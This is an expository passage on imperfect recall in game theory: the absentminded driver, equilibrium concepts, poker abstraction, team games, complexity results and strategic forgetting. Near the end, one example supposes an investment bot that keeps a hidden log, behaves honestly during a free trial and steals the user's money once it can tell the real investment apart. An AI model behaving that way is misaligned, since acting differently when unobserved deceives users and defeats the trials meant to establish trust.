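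*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* ranks such equilibria by how much a player can change at once. In a Nash equilibrium she can change her whole strategy. In a weaker "evidential" equilibrium she can change her behaviour at one information set, on all visits to it. In the weakest, "causal" equilibrium, she can change her behaviour on only one visit. Evidential and causal equilibria coincide without absentmindedness, which is why the L plan is an equilibrium of both kinds in the match-nature game. Nash and evidential equilibria coincide if each player has only one information set, as in the game with the policeman, so only the causal kind exists there in behavioural strategies.

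Applied work has adopted the weakest kind of equilibrium. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) uses it for multi-round negotiations in which the respondent accepts the other side's preferred offer with the same probability in every round. The respondent forms beliefs about which round it is and chooses a best reply, treating its own behaviour in later rounds as fixed.

### What a slip tells a player about herself

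Hillas and Kvasov are closer to Halpern and Pass, since they too let a player draw a plan and change it at several information sets together. But when a player considers a collection of sets, Hillas and Kvasov let her change her actions only at those sets, so they don't have to define what comes after what. This doesn't limit her, because she can always consider a larger collection. They object that it is too weak to test one set at a time, together with whatever follows it. Kuhn's game supports this objection because neither of player 1's sets follows the other, so selves that fail to coordinate would pass the test. Halpern and Pass's preliminary definition has this weakness, but their final one avoids it by using collections.

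According to Halpern and Pass, the two definitions are equivalent without absentmindedness, but with it they can differ on information sets that a player's strategy never reaches. Their example is a one-player game with three decision nodes.

1. At the first node, the player can stop for a payoff of 2 or go on.
2. If she goes on, she can take 1 or pass.
3. If she passes, she comes to a node in the same information set as the first. Stopping there gives her 0, and going on gives her 1.5.

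She should obviously stop at once, as she does under both definitions. The definitions differ on what she should plan to do at the second node, which she can reach only by failing to stop. For Halpern and Pass, going on was a slip, and she still expects to stop when she next faces that choice. Passing would then give her 0, so she should take 1. On Hillas and Kvasov's definition, as Halpern and Pass understand it, she infers from having gone on once that her strategy is to go on. She expects to do so again, so passing is worth 1.5 and she should pass.

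The game tree doesn't settle which of these players is right, because it doesn't include the cause of the slip. If her finger hit the wrong button, she can infer little about her next press. If she has misremembered which button she meant to press, she will probably make the same mistake again. Piccione and Rubinstein similarly asked why the driver's change of mind at one exit should not indicate what he will do at the next.

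### An answer or a different question

The reconsideration game resolves the conflict between the driver's two plans, but only by adding several assumptions to the original problem.

- Chance decides when a player reconsiders, and the probability is the same at every node.
- She can reconsider only once.
- She remembers her new plan.
- The driver cannot tell whether he is reconsidering now or did so at an earlier exit.

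Halpern and Pass state these assumptions explicitly and argue that the approach corresponds to Piccione and Rubinstein's reasoning. There is a good case for this, because the driver in the reconsideration game can consistently assume both that he followed the old plan at any earlier exit and that his new choice will bind him at the next. Opportunities to reconsider are rare, so he probably didn't have one earlier. His new choice binds him later because he remembers it and gets no further opportunity to reconsider.

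The preference for leaving with probability 2/3 is sound if the driver reconsiders only rarely, but not if he does so at every opportunity. A driver who thinks carefully at every exit has ε = 1, so he always reconsiders at the first exit and decides to leave with probability 1/3, as he planned at the bar. Halpern's earlier rule, which allowed reconsideration only on the first visit, gave the same answer.

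The result also depends on the assumption that the driver cannot distinguish reconsidering now from having reconsidered before. If he could, he would always continue at the exit where he reconsidered, and if he came to another exit, he would know that it was the second and leave. With his belief of 3/5, this would be worth (3/5) × 4 + (2/5) × 1 = 14/5, much more than 9/5. Halpern and Pass exclude this because the original exits look alike to him, but a driver who remembers a change of plan might well remember when he made it.

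A driver who cannot randomize also benefits from being able to reconsider. If he plans to continue unless he reconsiders, and then to exit, his expected payoff is (1 − ε)(1 + 3ε), or 1.17 when ε is 0.1, compared with 1 for going on to the motel. The interruptions occur at random, so they randomize his choice for him. The payoffs above 4/3 in the table also arise because the opportunity to reconsider gives the driver a random signal that he can remember, which the original tree lacks.

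The reconsideration game is therefore a new decision problem, and its consistent solution cannot show that the original tree had one. Halpern and Pass likewise describe reconsideration under imperfect recall as "considering a different but related game". Piccione and Rubinstein wanted to show that the answer depends on details the usual model leaves out, and every assumption in the list is such a detail. The reconsideration game supports their claim and removes the inconsistency for anyone willing to accept these assumptions.

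Halpern and Pass think the right definition depends partly on why players forget. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, Halpern and Pass (2014) report that the ex ante and interim notions coincide under natural assumptions when players choose programs and using memory lowers their payoffs. For games in general, they suggest leaving forgetfulness out of the tree. The tree for bridge would show only the uncertainty that a player with a perfect memory would have, such as which cards the others hold. A separate description of the player's method would specify which bids and cards she keeps track of and whether she remembers a change of strategy. Her information sets would then depend partly on her method, so changing it could change them.

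## Game-playing programs and teams that forget by design

*Imperfect-Recall Games* argues that imperfect recall is more useful for describing artificial agents than for describing people. A program's designer decides what it forgets, so its information sets can be specified without guessing what it will forget, as a modeler must do for a person. The paper's examples include poker programs that drop details to save memory, teams whose members cannot talk to one another, and a driving assistant that must judge a driver's skill without storing data about the driver.

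### Merging poker hands to save memory

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards and bets over four rounds, while five shared cards come face up. Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, count about 2.4 billion combinations of private and shared cards that a player could see in the last round, even when combinations that differ only in how the suits are named are counted as one. The different ways the betting can go multiply the number of situations further. Designers therefore sort hands into groups and compute one strategy for each group, a method called abstraction.

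Leduc hold'em, a toy version of the game, shows how this leads to forgetting. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card and bets, then one shared card is dealt face up and they bet again. A player whose card pairs with the shared card wins, and otherwise the higher private card wins. Suppose a player holds a queen and the shared card is a jack. Of the four cards her opponent could have, she ties with the other queen and loses to the other jack and both kings. If she holds a jack and the shared card is a queen, she also ties with one card and loses to three.

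Popular sorting methods compare hands only by such records of wins, ties and losses, so they put these two hands in the same group. They sort the nine possible hands in the second round into three groups. In the first round, however, the program had separate groups for a jack and a queen. If the betting has been the same, it must now play both hands alike, as if it had forgotten which of the two cards it held.

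On the epistemic reading, the merged information set is false, because the card is still on the table and the program could read it again. On the structural reading it is correct, because the strategy table has only one row for the two hands. Fu and colleagues describe abstraction in the same way, writing that it "does not directly alter the game itself" but changes the strategies available. The program has to play both hands the same way because its memory is limited, even though it could tell them apart. Absentmindedness doesn't arise, because each information set keeps the full record of the betting.

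Ignoring earlier rounds can erase many distinctions between hands. For the real game, a sorting method that does so finds 2,337,912 groups in the third round but only 20,687 in the fourth. No more cards are dealt after the fourth round, so the method has fewer outcomes to compare and groups more hands together. If it also records which groups a hand passed through earlier, it finds 638,585,633 groups in the fourth round.

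Fu and colleagues tested the difference on a smaller game with 40 cards and three betting rounds. The last round had 3,957 groups without the history and 51,228 with it, compared with 62,020 when they merged only hands that differ in how the suits are named. They solved each version with counterfactual regret minimization, an algorithm that plays a game repeatedly and shifts towards actions that would have done better. They measured how much an opponent could gain against the resulting strategies in the full game. The strategies without history were much easier to exploit, while those with history did almost as well as the ones from the 62,020 groups.

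But the version with history had about 13 times as many groups, so the experiment doesn't show that a designer with room for only 4,000 groups should use them to record the past. The usual argument for forgetting is that it frees memory for distinguishing current situations more finely, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* credits forgetting with a key part in the first superhuman programs for no-limit hold'em.

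In poker, the distinction between what the rules allow and what the player knows changes the answer. The solver finds the best strategies among those that play all hands in a merged set the same way, but a real opponent can play those hands differently. A strategy can therefore be in equilibrium in the abstracted game and lose money in the real one. Dividing hands into finer groups can even produce a worse strategy, since the guarantee against this assumes perfect recall and an opponent whose hands aren't merged.

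### A team as one player

Isbell's idea that the "player" can be an organization applies directly to team games. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* gives an example in which two teammates, whom we can call the sender and the receiver, play against an eavesdropper.

Chance picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and shows it to the sender, who announces 0 or 1 aloud. The receiver and the eavesdropper each guess what chance picked. The team gets 1 if the receiver is right and the eavesdropper is wrong, and −1 otherwise.

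Suppose first that the teammates randomize separately. Let q be the probability, after the announcement, that chance picked 1, and let g be the probability that the receiver guesses 1. If the eavesdropper guesses 1, the team wins with probability (1 − q)(1 − g). If he guesses 0, it wins with probability qg. He chooses the guess that is worse for the team, so the team does best by setting g = 1 − q, which makes both probabilities equal to q(1 − q). This is at most 1/4, so the team's payoff is at most 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. The team can get −1/2 if the announcement reveals nothing about the number and the receiver guesses at random.

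The teammates do better if they toss a coin in private before the game. On heads, the sender tells the truth and the receiver repeats the announcement. On tails, the sender lies and the receiver guesses the opposite. The receiver is always right, but the eavesdropper doesn't know how the coin landed and learns nothing from the announcement. He is wrong half the time, so the team's payoff is 0. The team can't do better, since an eavesdropper who guesses at random is right half the time whatever the team does.

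If a modeller draws the teammates as one player, that player sees the number, makes an announcement, and has forgotten the number by the time it guesses. But the sender still remembers the number, and the receiver never saw it. The tree doesn't distinguish forgetting from never having known. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* points out that adding nodes where a player has nothing to decide can turn any game with hidden moves into an equivalent game with forgetting.

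As with Alice's coin toss at breakfast, the information set doesn't show everything the player knows. A receiver who remembers heads and hears "1" knows that the number is 1.

The tree alone doesn't determine whether the game is worth −1/2 or 0 to the team. The value also depends on what the members can carry into the game, so a modeller of a team game has to specify this. *Efficient representations* allows the team to draw a joint plan at random, which suits bridge partners who can talk before the game. *Imperfect-Recall Games* allows only separate randomization, because remembering a joint draw would "imply a form of memory". This suits a program that erases everything between decisions.

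### A coordinator with perfect recall

*Efficient representations* solves team games by replacing the forgetful player with a coordinator who has perfect recall. The coordinator knows only what every team member knows. He can't see the sender's number, so he gives the sender an instruction that covers both numbers, such as "say 1 if you see 1, and 0 if you see 0". There are four such instructions: tell the truth, lie, always say 0, and always say 1. The coordinator can work out the number from the announcement if he chose truth or lying, but he learns nothing if he chose a fixed announcement. He then tells the receiver what to guess.

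The coordinator can be imaginary. The teammates agree on his whole plan before play, and each privately works out what instructions he would give. Because the coordinator never forgets an instruction or an announcement, his information sets describe what he knows as well as limit what he can do, and standard algorithms for games with perfect recall apply.

The new game can be very large, depending on a number k that measures how much information the team members may fail to share. If k is 1, they all have the same information. For a game with depth d and at most b actions at each decision, the coordinator's tree can have on the order of b^(dk) nodes. A more compact diagram merges paths that leave the coordinator in the same position, and has size at most on the order of |H|(b + 1)^(k+1), where |H| is the number of nodes in the original tree. With two actions, ten moves and k = 3, the first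 formula gives about a billion and the second about 166,000. In the paper's experiments, the compact method was much faster than earlier ones when k was low.

The method excludes absentmindedness. This is reasonable for bridge, but it means that the method can't handle the driver.

### What each equilibrium lets a player change

*Imperfect-Recall Games* covers absentmindedness and compares Nash equilibria with equilibria based on evidential and causal decision theory. A player following evidential decision theory chooses the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, while one following causal decision theory chooses the action with the best effects.

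| Equilibrium | What a player can change | Beliefs that fit the test | Driver's chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Her whole strategy | None needed | 2/3 |
| Evidential | Her behaviour at one information set, on every visit | Each path's probability divided among its visits | 2/3 |
| Causal | Her action on one visit | Each visit counted separately | 2/3 |

The beliefs in the table follow the pairings in Tewolde and colleagues' earlier work on one-player games. *Imperfect-Recall Games* doesn't need these beliefs, because it measures every gain from a standpoint before the game begins.

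All three kinds give the driver the same advice because his payoff, 4p − 3p², has a single peak, and at any other value of p some small change would improve it. Their advice can differ on a longer highway, where the driver gets 6 for continuing twice and then leaving, and nothing otherwise. His expected payoff is 6p²(1 − p), which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 8/9. But always leaving, which is worth 0, is also a causal equilibrium, because a driver who expects to leave at the next exit gains nothing by continuing at this one. An evidential driver rejects this plan because tossing a fair coin at every exit would give him 3/4 on average.

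Evidential equilibria can be bad too. Suppose a player chooses left or right, forgets her choice, and chooses again. She gets 1 for two lefts, 2 for two rights, and 0 otherwise. Choosing left twice is an evidential equilibrium because at each decision she takes her other choice as given, so switching to right would get her 0. This remains true however much she gets for two rights.

Measuring gains from before the game also affects how much a mistake counts. If a player reaches a node with probability 0.01 and could gain 1 there by acting differently, the planner counts a gain of 0.01, while a player already at the node counts a gain of 1. *Imperfect-Recall Games* argues that the planner's measure is better for artificial agents and teams, which should care about their overall results. The planner's measure also doesn't require deciding what a player would believe at an information set she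 never reaches.

A player's choices at information sets she never reaches don't affect her payoff, however foolish they are. *The Value of Recall* describes a one-player game where, for this reason, better memory creates a new, worse equilibrium. The player avoids part of the tree because she expects to act badly there, and she never corrects the bad plan because she never gets there. Requiring her to take every action with at least a small probability removes the problem.

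### How hard the equilibria are to find

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. A problem in P can be solved in time that grows only polynomially. For a problem in NP, a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if nobody knows a fast way to find one. For a problem in Σ₂ᴾ, the check itself may require solving an NP problem.

The class ∃ℝ contains questions about whether some real numbers satisfy a list of polynomial equations and inequalities, and ∃∀ℝ adds a condition that must hold for all values of further variables. PPAD, PLS and CLS contain search problems that always have a solution. A fixed-point argument guarantees a solution for problems in PPAD, and repeated local improvement guarantees one for problems in PLS. CLS contains the problems that are in both PPAD and PLS. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs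 to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

The table gives the results in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, some of which come from earlier work. "Fine" precision means the allowed error can be exponentially small in the size of the game, and "coarse" means it is only polynomially small.

| Equilibrium | One player | Several players |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Deciding whether a target payoff is possible: ∃ℝ-complete exactly, NP-complete at either precision | Deciding whether an equilibrium exists: ∃ℝ-hard and in ∃∀ℝ exactly, Σ₂ᴾ-complete at either precision |
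| Evidential | Finding an equilibrium: PLS-complete at fine precision and in P at coarse precision, if the number of actions per information set is constant | Deciding whether an equilibrium exists: the same as for Nash |
| Causal | Finding an equilibrium: CLS-complete at fine precision, in P at coarse precision | Finding an equilibrium: PPAD-complete at either precision |

Causal equilibria are the easiest to find. They can differ from evidential equilibria only when a player is absentminded. The hardness results hold even in games without chance moves, because an absentminded player's own randomizing can take the place of chance.

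*Efficient representations* shows that drawing a joint plan also changes the difficulty for teams and other players who are not absentminded. If both sides have imperfect recall, finding the strategy with the best worst-case payoff is Σ₂ᴾ-complete when players must randomize separately and Δ₂ᴾ-complete when they can draw a plan beforehand. A program could solve any problem in Δ₂ᴾ in polynomial time with repeated calls to an NP solver, and computer scientists believe this class is easier than Σ₂ᴾ.

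*Imperfect-Recall Games* ends by asking whether causal reasoning is more suitable for agents with limited computing power. The results show that it takes less computation, but the resulting equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan. Separating the readings clarifies the problem but doesn't change the answer to these calculations. A player's payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities she chooses, and each kind of equilibrium is a condition on that polynomial. A solver can test all three conditions without representing what anyone thinks at a node.

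### Proving that a plan is the best

The usual way to maximize a polynomial is to start somewhere and make small improvements until none is possible. In these games such a search can stop at any causal equilibrium, including a bad one. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, instead look for a proof that no plan can beat a given payoff. For the driver, the proof is one line:

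4/3 − (4p − 3p²) = 3(p − 2/3)².

A square is never negative, so no p gives more than 4/3, and p = 2/3 gives exactly that. For larger games, the method searches for the lowest upper bound on the payoff that it can prove with sums of squares. If that bound is still too high, the method repeats the search with polynomials of higher degree.

In one-player games, the limits converge to the best payoff. A variant of the method reaches the best payoff after finitely many steps for almost all payoffs. Without absentmindedness, another variant is exact at level ℓ + 1, where ℓ is the number of information sets. Absentmindedness makes the problem harder because repeated visits to an information set multiply a probability by itself, as in the driver's p². In games with several players, the method searches for a Nash equilibrium or a proof that none exists.

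Zheng and colleagues compared the sum-of-squares method with a local search on random polynomials that represent one-player games with three actions per information set. They generated 50 polynomials of each size and ran the local search from 100 random starting points on each. The sum-of-squares method always found the best plan and proved that it was the best. On average, 71% to 88% of the starting points led the local search to that plan, depending on the size, but in some games only about 1% did.

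The time needed to be certain of the answer grows quickly with the number of information sets and the degree of the polynomials. With polynomials of degree 4, the method took 0.02 seconds for two information sets and about 44 minutes for nine. With two information sets and degree 16, it took about 28 minutes. Poker has far too many information sets for this approach. The method computes the planner's answer, so it needs only the structural reading of information sets.

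### What better memory is worth

*The Value of Recall* measures the loss from forgetting by dividing a player's payoff if she remembered everything she once knew by her payoff without that memory, assuming payoffs are never negative. The driver would get 4 if he could tell the exits apart, but gets 4/3 because he can't, so his value of recall is 3.

One can bound this ratio without finding the best plan by multiplying each end point's payoff by the highest probability with which the driver could reach it. He can get home with probability at most 1/4 and can reach the motel for certain, and the product is 1 in both cases. His best plan is therefore worth at least 1, so the ratio is at most 4.

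With one player, only absentmindedness and chance moves can make recall valuable. Forgetting the door doesn't hurt Alice if she plans well, because nothing in her problem depends on chance. In the worst case for absentmindedness, a player must choose left n/2 times and then right n/2 times, without knowing how many choices she has already made. She can do no better than toss a fair coin each time, so she succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ and the ratio is 2ⁿ. In the worst case for chance, she sees one of n equally likely signals and must name it twice, but forgets it after naming it once. She succeeds with probability 1/n, so the ratio is n.

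With several players, better memory can make everyone worse off. In the paper's example, Alice tries out an investment bot in a free trial before deciding whether to trust it with her money. If the bot cheats during the trial, she loses nothing and the game ends. A bot that can't tell the trial from the real investment does best to act honestly in both, so Alice invests and both gain. A bot that remembers the trial will act honestly until it has her money and then steal it. Alice expects this, so she doesn't invest and neither of them gains.

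The epistemic reading matters here. Suppose the bot's designer puts the trial and the real investment in one information set, but the bot keeps a hidden log. The strategies in the tree are still honest, but the bot can use the log to recognize the real investment and steal the money. Alice needs to know that the information set describes the bot's actual memory, or that something else prevents the bot from acting differently after the trial.

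### Choosing to forget

*Conditional Recall* (2025) makes forgetting a move in the game. Before acting, a player may take an imaginary pill that merges some of her later information sets. She can take it only once, she remembers taking it, and the other players see her take it. The pill can cause absentmindedness.

In an example that the paper credits to Wei Dai, a seller meets the same customer on two days. The customer wants one item each day and values it at v, the same amount on both days. The seller knows only that v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If she remembers him, she charges 0.3 on the first day. She charges 0.6 on the second day if he bought and 0.3 if he didn't. The customer knows that buying will raise the price, so he buys on the first day only if v is at least 0.6. On average, the seller earns

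0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45.

If she takes the pill and forgets him overnight, she charges 0.5 on both days. The customer has no reason to hold back, so he buys on both days if v is at least 0.5. She earns 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

A binding promise to charge 0.5 on both days would give the same result. The seller's payoff is therefore the same under both readings, provided something enforces the merged set. But if she only pretends to forget, she can charge 0.5 on the first day, then keep that price for a customer who bought and offer 0.25 to one who didn't. Her average payoff rises to 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.5625, as long as customers believe her. If they suspect the trick, some will refuse to buy on the first day and wait for the lower price.

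The paper also considers the sale of information. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but once she has seen it she has no need to pay. If she can commit to forgetting it whenever she declines to buy, the seller can safely show it to her. A person can't make that commitment convincingly, but a program might, by running inside secure hardware that proves to outsiders which code it is running and deletes the data afterwards. According to the paper, attackers have found ways to extract information from such hardware. If a copy survives, the player knows more than her information set shows, and the other players were wrong to rely on it.

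### Programs that pay for memory

In Halpern and Pass's computational games, a player's payoff depends on both the outcome and the resources her program uses. If using memory lowers her payoff enough, she may rationally choose a program that forgets, so her information sets depend on the strategy she chooses.

The match-nature game shows how this could work. Suppose that a program can store one note at x1, "play L", for a cost of c. Without the note, its best plan is the R plan, which is worth 3. With the note, it can also continue from x1 and play L, so it can tell x3 from x4. If it pays only when it stores the note, its expected payoff is

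(3 − c)/2 + 4/2 = 3.5 − c/2.

This is more than 3 if c is below 1. A player who reconsiders at x1 makes the same choice, since she compares 2 from stopping with 3 − c from storing the note and continuing. The two choices agree because the planner can choose from the start a program that includes any switch she would later want to make, and both the planner and the player at x1 include c in their payoffs.

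Distinguishing what the rules allow from what the player knows changes the answer here, because the player can pay for a combination of actions that the original tree forbids by requiring the same choice throughout an information set. The designer of a poker program faces a similar choice when deciding whether another group of hands is worth the memory.

This agreement between the planner and the player who reconsiders depends on how the deduction for memory is made. Suppose instead that using a program that can store the note reduces the payoff by 0.7 on every run, whether or not it stores anything. The planner then expects 3.5 − 0.7 = 2.8 from it and prefers the simpler program, which yields 3. But a player who has started with the simpler program and reaches x1 would gain by switching, since she would get 2.3 after the deduction instead of 2.
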